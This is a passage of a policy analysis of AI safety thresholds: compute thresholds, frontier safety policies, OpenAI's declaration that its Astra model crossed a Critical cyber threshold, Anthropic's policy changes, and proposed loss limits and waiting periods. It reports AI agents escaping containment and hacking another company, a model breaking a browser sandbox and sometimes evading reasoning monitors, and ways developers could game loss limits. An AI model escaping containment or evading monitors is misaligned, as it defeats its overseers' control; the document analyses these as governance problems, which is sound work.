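Existing laws provide for revising their thresholds in several ways. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. New York's new office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California is more cautious. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

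California's instructions to the department are close to the three tests. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can verify. Its first deadline is less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would match Europe's and probably bring many of the missing models back under the law, but California's threshold would then differ from New York's just as New York's law takes effect.

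Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition that moves with the technology. One version is a relative threshold, such as one that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it is hard to verify, because every developer would need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may be keeping secret. If outsiders had thought the largest run was 3 × 10^26 when it was 10^26, they would have set the threshold three times too high.

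A schedule preserves more of the threshold's value as a focal point. The parties could agree now that the threshold will fall by a factor of ten on 1 January of every second year, so that everyone knows the number in advance and nobody has to propose a cut. This is a little over a threefold reduction each year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold will be about 13 times too high after four years, compared with about 1,300 times without the schedule. The parties would still need to agree on the first number and on who may suspend the schedule, but only once.

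Any cap on training compute that keeps falling will eventually cover equipment that universities and small companies own. Inspectors would then have too many places to visit, and the cap would forbid a lot of harmless work. A falling cap can therefore work for some years, but the parties need to use that time to find another way to control the danger.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds propose a much smaller role for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using training compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer attention, then using other evidence to decide what precautions each one needs. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, and the filter spares nearly all companies any further work. Developers can also estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

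This is a good defence against the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because a mistake leads only to a report or an examination. It works less well against the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because a model below it may never be examined further. The defence also gets weaker as the duties get heavier, since developers then gain more by staying just below the threshold. California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November 2026, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

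Regulators can reduce misses by applying the filter to companies as well as models. California already does this in part. According to the California Department of Technology, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If Anthropic has trained one model of that size, it has to maintain a safety framework, although it may not have to send the state a separate report on each smaller model. The law also requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. A company that never starts training a model above 10^26 is exempt from all these requirements, however capable its models are. A drafter could close that gap by adding an alternative trigger, such as a company's yearly spending on AI research, which auditors already know how to check.

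Once a compute threshold has determined which models a law covers, the threshold for reporting incidents has to be clear too. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A duty to report whenever a model gains access to another organisation's systems without permission would be easier to apply, because nobody would first have to agree on how much harm the model had done.

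## Apply the tests to frontier safety policies

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model because it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. Frontier safety policies, most of which are if-then commitments, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead. These thresholds are more relevant to the danger than compute is, but so far they have been less crisp.

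### What twelve policies share

In the Seoul pledge of May 2024, developers promised to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) quotes this as the heart of the commitments. The promise to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025 was crisp, because anyone could check whether a company had done so. But each company chose its own thresholds, so the pledge did not give them a shared threshold to coordinate on.

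METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and four smaller developers. None is from a Chinese company, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. Anterola and colleagues report METR's count of what the policies contain.

| Element | Policies that have it, out of 12 |
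|---|---|
| Ways of holding the company accountable | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A rule on how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

The count shows that the developers have converged on a type of document, but not that they have set the same thresholds. Two policies both count as having thresholds even if one company would release a model that the other would withhold. METR cautions that each policy is unique. The count also includes a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since rewritten.

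### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Cyberattacks are a good place to compare the policies because testers can measure hacking skill more directly than, for example, the ability to help build a biological weapon. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, but OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

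| Policy | Cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Nothing specific to cyber |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Stronger protection against theft, and a safety case before outside release |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls during development |
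| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model builds working zero-day attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but did not set a threshold, saying the right one was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, released in February 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests its models for hacking skill and can restrict a model whenever it likes. But because the policy has no cyber threshold, rivals cannot say that a Claude model has crossed it.

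Two outsiders with the same evidence would often disagree about whether a model had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. They would have to estimate how much damage attackers would do with the model and how much they would do without any generative AI, and test results don't settle either figure. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anterola and colleagues think that its threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same harm. But Google DeepMind's depends on harm and OpenAI's on capability, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's.

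OpenAI's thresholds are easier to apply because a tester can see whether a model breaks into a system. But words such as "many" and "hardened" are still vague, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what they meant.

### Astra crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

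Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

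An outsider could reasonably object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. Another could reply that a model able to break into these two could surely break into many others. If readers of this evidence split 70 to 30, two of them picked at random would disagree 42 percent of the time. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment", so its own leaders settle such disputes, and in this case they decided against their commercial interest.

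OpenAI's response is harder to assess. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice it stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. From 7 August it paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in training, but the threshold did not cause that pause, which OpenAI had begun because its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

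OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, then released the model two days later. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. One of Astra's main safeguards is a system that monitors the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to, though it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, and an outsider who disagreed would have had no agreed standard to appeal to.

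Still, the threshold had some effect. OpenAI publicly declared the crossing, though no law required it to, and delayed its most important product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work.

OpenAI's later rules were crisper than the threshold. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI announced on 18 November that it trains frontier models in environments with no internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An embedded evaluator could test both claims in an afternoon, and two evaluators would almost certainly agree on the result.

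### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included this promise, committing the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

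Anthropic changed much of the detail in between, as its change log records:

- In October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own stopped triggering stricter safeguards and became a "checkpoint" that triggered more tests. Anthropic also stopped naming tests in advance, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.
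- In May 2025, it decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It applied that standard to a model for the first time eight days later.

Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. Tests go out of date, and a few dishonest employees may add little to the danger a standard is meant to address. But when a company adjusts a requirement days before it takes effect, its rivals can't tell where it will stop, as with Schelling's negotiator who has fallen back from 50 percent to 49.

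Version 3.0, released in February 2026, ended the promise itself. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports a second reason, that the capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected.

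The first reason is that of a hunter in the stag hunt described earlier who no longer trusts the others. Holding back alone has the worst payoff, so a promise to do so whatever happens is hard to believe. Anthropic can argue that rivals never counted on its promise, and that a weaker promise it will keep is worth more to them. The old promise also had an exception, since the 2025 policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

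The case against the change is that Anthropic gave up its position before anyone had forced it to. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worried about the loss of binary thresholds. He told *Time* magazine that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. His objection about discreteness seems right. Outsiders could at least try to check whether Anthropic was following a rule to stop if it lacked the safeguards, whereas now they get a report explaining why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

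The new policy is easier to check in some respects. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. These duties are much crisper than the old promise, but a developer can fulfil all of them without slowing down.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies' policies take account of what rivals do, but in different ways.

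OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

Google DeepMind treats what rivals do as one factor among several. If a publicly available model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, releasing its own model adds less risk, so Google DeepMind may find the remaining risk acceptable. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that would "match or exceed" what others apply to similar models. Neither provision requires an announcement when the company uses it.

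Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has catastrophic risk under control, it will match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay its own models until it can. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or until it loses the lead. In a close race against one careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

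Such clauses could stabilise cooperation. A developer gains less from cutting corners if its rivals then speed up too, which gives it a reason not to start. An escape clause also makes a commitment easier to sign and to believe, since no company has to promise to hold back while its rivals pull ahead.

These exceptions could also remove the limit in practice, because the least careful developer sets the level for everyone else. Suppose five rivals have comparable models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing one without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With ten rivals it is 65 percent. As more companies reach the frontier, an exception written for emergencies comes to apply most of the time.

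On this point, OpenAI's clause is clearly the better one to copy, because it requires a company to keep its security above its rival's rather than letting it match. If two companies may each match the other, both can settle at a low level and stay there. Each can justify its weak security by the other's, even after the careless rival that started it has reformed. This can't happen if each must stay above the other, since they can't both be above.

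Anthropic's version has a different weakness. If Anthropic is 90 percent sure of each of four rivals, as in the stag hunt, it is only about two-thirds sure of all four, which is hardly strong evidence. The clause also lacks the date or quota that a conditional promise needs to take effect, so every developer could adopt it and keep weak safeguards. Anthropic notes that it will often lack the information to tell which clause applies.

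A drafter who has to include such a clause can limit the damage. The company using it should have to name the rival's model on the day it relaxes anything. The exception should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless somebody outside the company confirms that the rival's safeguards are still inadequate. Other companies would then at least know when the exception had been used and when it was due to end.

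### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks like one of the crispest in any policy, because it contains a number. A developer can cross it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines through four conditions:

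1. The company observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. The rate is also twice the fastest that it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
3. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more chips.
4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

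Anthropic carefully defines "double" the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the old rate would bring in two. Suppose computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Double the rate would then be an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold. A reader who assumed 18-fold would conclude that the threshold had been reached when progress was only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

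The four conditions are still a problem for discreteness. Suppose that in a close case, an honest assessor has a 90 percent chance of finding each condition met, independently of the rest. Two assessors would disagree about any one condition 18 percent of the time. Each would find all four met 66 percent of the time, so they would disagree about the overall verdict 45 percent of the time. The conditions exist to prevent false alarms, but each one adds another point on which assessors can disagree.

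Anthropic also revised the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that AI's help would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to cancel it out. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of that prospectus.

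- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
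- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than by current models.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits for leaving out a material risk, which may be why investors heard about the crossing first.

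The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because one is about a model and the other is about the company. But they reveal a flaw in the threshold. Its second route measures the pace of a whole company's research, while Anthropic's policy attaches some of the consequences to models. For instance, Anthropic must send a risk report with significant redactions to outside reviewers if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Read literally, that duty does not yet apply if the company has crossed the threshold but no model has.

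The word "expect" makes the line even less precise. Suppose a company's research runs at 1.5 times the old rate and gains 0.1 every month. If the company goes by what it observes, it will cross the line in five months. If it looks three months ahead, it will cross in two, and if it looks six months ahead, it has already crossed. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look, and according to Zinner, the filing did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't describe because of redactions. So outsiders can't check Anthropic's declaration that it has crossed the line.

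Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. Benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waits for them will respond late. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the line by mid-July was not published until November, and even then most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A line based on forecasts allows a timely response, but outsiders have to take the forecasts on trust, whereas observations are easier to verify. A drafter could use both, with a forecast triggering an outside review and an observed doubling triggering the restraint.

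Anthropic's response to crossing the threshold was modest. It told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its policy does not require a pause at this threshold. Instead, the company plans to do ambitious research on security, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment more systematically, and improve its attacks on its own safeguards. The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and call for a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard on its own.

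The crossing also did not oblige any rival to act. Google DeepMind's nearest threshold applies when AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it gives no number. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI does not define "several". Three months at that rate would bring 15 months of progress, and seven months would bring almost three years. The post also objects that OpenAI used no outside evaluators for this category when it assessed GPT-5.5. It proposes that OpenAI halt once an independent body judges that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. Outsiders could verify this threshold more easily, though testers would struggle to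 assemble enough two-month tasks.

### Can the companies share a floor?

Anterola and colleagues try to standardise these thresholds. They propose a minimum for each danger and a shared procedure for measuring it, though any company could still set a stricter threshold for itself. One of them works at the French Center for AI Safety, which organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their common unit is expected harm. They divide each danger into pathways, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of target. The expected harm from a pathway is

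attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

and the harm due to AI is the difference between the total with AI and the total without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, the total rises to $300 million, of which $200 million is due to AI. The researchers then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If limiting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, $40 million remains. Letting anyone download the model could push the figure above $200 million, because users could strip out its safeguards.

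This expresses Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's in the same units. It also shows assessors exactly where they disagree, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement. An attack usually has several stages, and all of them have to work. If each of five stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. Two experts who differ this slightly about each stage will therefore differ almost twofold in their estimates of the harm.

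The data are also poor. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. One of its benchmarks is the definition of catastrophic risk in the California and New York laws, which includes damage of more than $1 billion. A model would add $1 billion by increasing the cost of cybercrime by 1 percent if the low end of the range is right, but by only 0.1 percent if the high end is. The comparison is also loose because California's figure applies to a single incident and the estimate covers a whole year. The researchers chose the success rates, the numbers of attacks and the release adjustments themselves, and call them illustrative. They could not match OpenAI's Critical threshold with anything from the other two companies, since neither has an equivalent. Their cyber floor therefore demonstrates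 the method, but nobody could enforce it yet.

The researchers applied the same method to biological weapons and found the evidence too thin to support any number, so they listed the missing evidence instead. This is uncomfortable because all three companies already have biological thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed them.

Their proposal for AI research drops expected harm altogether, because faster research could worsen almost every other danger and so has no single pathway to model. The procedure is to measure AI progress, establish the normal trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. The researchers consider this floor usable now and think it covers the language of all three companies.

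It is the most promising of the three as a focal point because every party would see the same number. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9, so companies that each chose their own method could report whichever figure suited them. If one organisation published the result, using one set of tests and one baseline period, there would be a single number, even if it was somewhat wrong.

The floor would still rely on observed progress, so it would trigger late. It would also miss models that a company keeps to itself, unless the company let somebody test them. And the companies would have to agree on the tests and the baseline soon, because once they can see which of them a particular baseline would bind first, they will bargain over where to set it. A common floor at twice the old rate, for example, would bind OpenAI much earlier than its own policy does.

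## Apply the tests to limits on loss, waiting periods and research compute

Frontier safety policies leave each company to judge when its own models have become dangerous. Three proposals from November 2026 rely on quantities that are easier to measure. OpenAI proposed limits on pretraining loss. Anthropic adopted a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In September, Amodei had called for slower capability gains without giving a figure, and each of these proposals would provide one.

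### OpenAI's common limits

A language model splits text into tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, over N tokens of text it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values OpenAI disclosed: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

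Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at noticing tests. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage that the forum writer Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

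A limit on loss has two advantages over a limit on training compute. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower loss from the same compute, so a limit on loss would catch an improvement that a compute threshold would miss. Developers can also use a model's loss to forecast how strong it will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes in his reply for Anthropic, so they could stop in time.

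Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is the obvious candidate, but it is narrower than it looks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the figures OpenAI disclosed, leaving out an internal model. In that fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

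| Fall in log-perplexity | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, the width of the window | 11 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.06, from 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |

Rivals arguing over whether to stop at 0.68 or 0.70 would therefore be arguing over seven weeks of progress. If they spaced later limits 0.02 apart, they would need to agree on a new safety milestone about every seven weeks or keep everyone at the current limit.

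The faster rate may not last. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent fall in loss is partly a backlog that will run out. The loss measure could also exaggerate the change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss figures showed a break in trend that two indexes of model capability did not. METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a 0.02 fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability.

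### Whose perplexity?

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently, so equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 7,600. Model A splits the file into 10,000 tokens and scores 0.76. Model B splits it into 13,000 shorter tokens and scores 0.58, which would put it far past OpenAI's window although it is no better than A. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignores this difference would bind Anthropic first.

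The arithmetic is easy to fix by measuring loss per character, which is 0.20 for both models if the file has 38,000 characters. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard and that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim's complaint was partly about manners. He thought a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

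The bargaining experiments support his point. If one company proposes a number in its private units, every other company has a reason to propose a number in its own units. The reply that OpenAI had no specific proposal in mind is also a problem, because parties can only converge on a line that somebody has drawn. A log-perplexity of 0.693 does stand out within OpenAI's window, because it equals a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of one coin toss per token. But the level of skill it represents depends on the tokenizer and the test text.

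The test text is the harder problem. OpenAI used files from its own codebase, which it can hardly share with competitors, and Anthropic measured its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values themselves. A common limit would require testing every company's model on the same text. Developers could train on the text if they had it, so a neutral body would have to keep it secret and run each company's raw model on it.

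### Raising the loss on purpose

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look worse. This is easier than making them look better, which is what most benchmarks encourage. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the skills it cares about. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as you like.

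A subtler trick would be to have the model put 5 percent of its probability on a meaningless token every time. That multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.95 and raises the log-perplexity by 0.051, which is equivalent to four months of progress at the recent rate. The developer's own software could ignore the meaningless token. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. An inspector with access to the raw model would probably notice this trick if she looked for it.

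### What loss leaves out

Stein-Perlman's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would not restrict later training. Kaplan lists this first among his three drawbacks. His figures, as oaoage summarizes them, include several OpenAI models and their scores on a capability index called the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
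| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained most of their lead over GPT-4o from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

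The second drawback Kaplan names is that developers can change the number by how they arrange training or format the test. The third is that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a limit, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers, and the result was similar with code and ordinary web text. This partly addresses the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's choice of code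 had distorted its curve.

Ivanov concluded that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers who had reached the limit would move their best people and chips to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's counter-proposal combines measures of overall capability, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The three measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but the parties would have to decide how to combine them. If a limit applied only when a model exceeded the thresholds for all three, a developer could avoid the limit by keeping one measure low. If exceeding any one threshold were enough, false alarms would be more common. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic also showed how uncertain a measure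 of research speed can be.

The milestone is the least crisp part of the proposal. Two companies could easily disagree about whether a new monitor is a "successor" to the old ones. A drafter could replace this wording with a test, such as having an outside panel hide 200 sabotage attempts among a model's ordinary tasks and lift the limit once a monitor catches 195. Everyone could see whether the monitor had passed, but passing would show only that it catches the kinds of sabotage the panel thought of. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

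He also objected that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited at the limit. If a rival stole them, the pause would probably end at once.

Even so, the exchange was useful because two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published figures they had kept secret, although they have not agreed on a number. Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and tied it to the White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to set shared standards. Mowshowitz called on other developers to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI.

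### Anthropic's fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He also restates his "race to the top" theory, in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good staff, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing staff. If he is right, a promise that Anthropic makes alone could spread without a treaty.

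The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the two main passages. In the first, Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, and at the other extreme a model might build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He proposes drawing the line with a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. In the second, Anthropic adopts a 14-day version "as an experiment".

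A waiting period addresses the problem of discreteness by using a model's age in days instead of how much it helps with research, which has no natural cutoff. Two weeks is easy to remember and means the same in Beijing as in San Francisco. But 60 and 90 days are just as memorable, and Amodei put all three numbers in one essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time. A rival that wants to copy the practice therefore can't be sure which number the others will settle on.

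The wording leaves three more things open.

Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days "after training". Read literally, it doesn't cover a model that is still in training, so a company could save a copy halfway through a run and use it before the 14 days began. Developers also keep training a model long after its main run, so they have some choice about which day counts as the end of training.

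The promised waiting period applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the one in the proposed law applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model slightly every week might never release one that was significantly better than the last.

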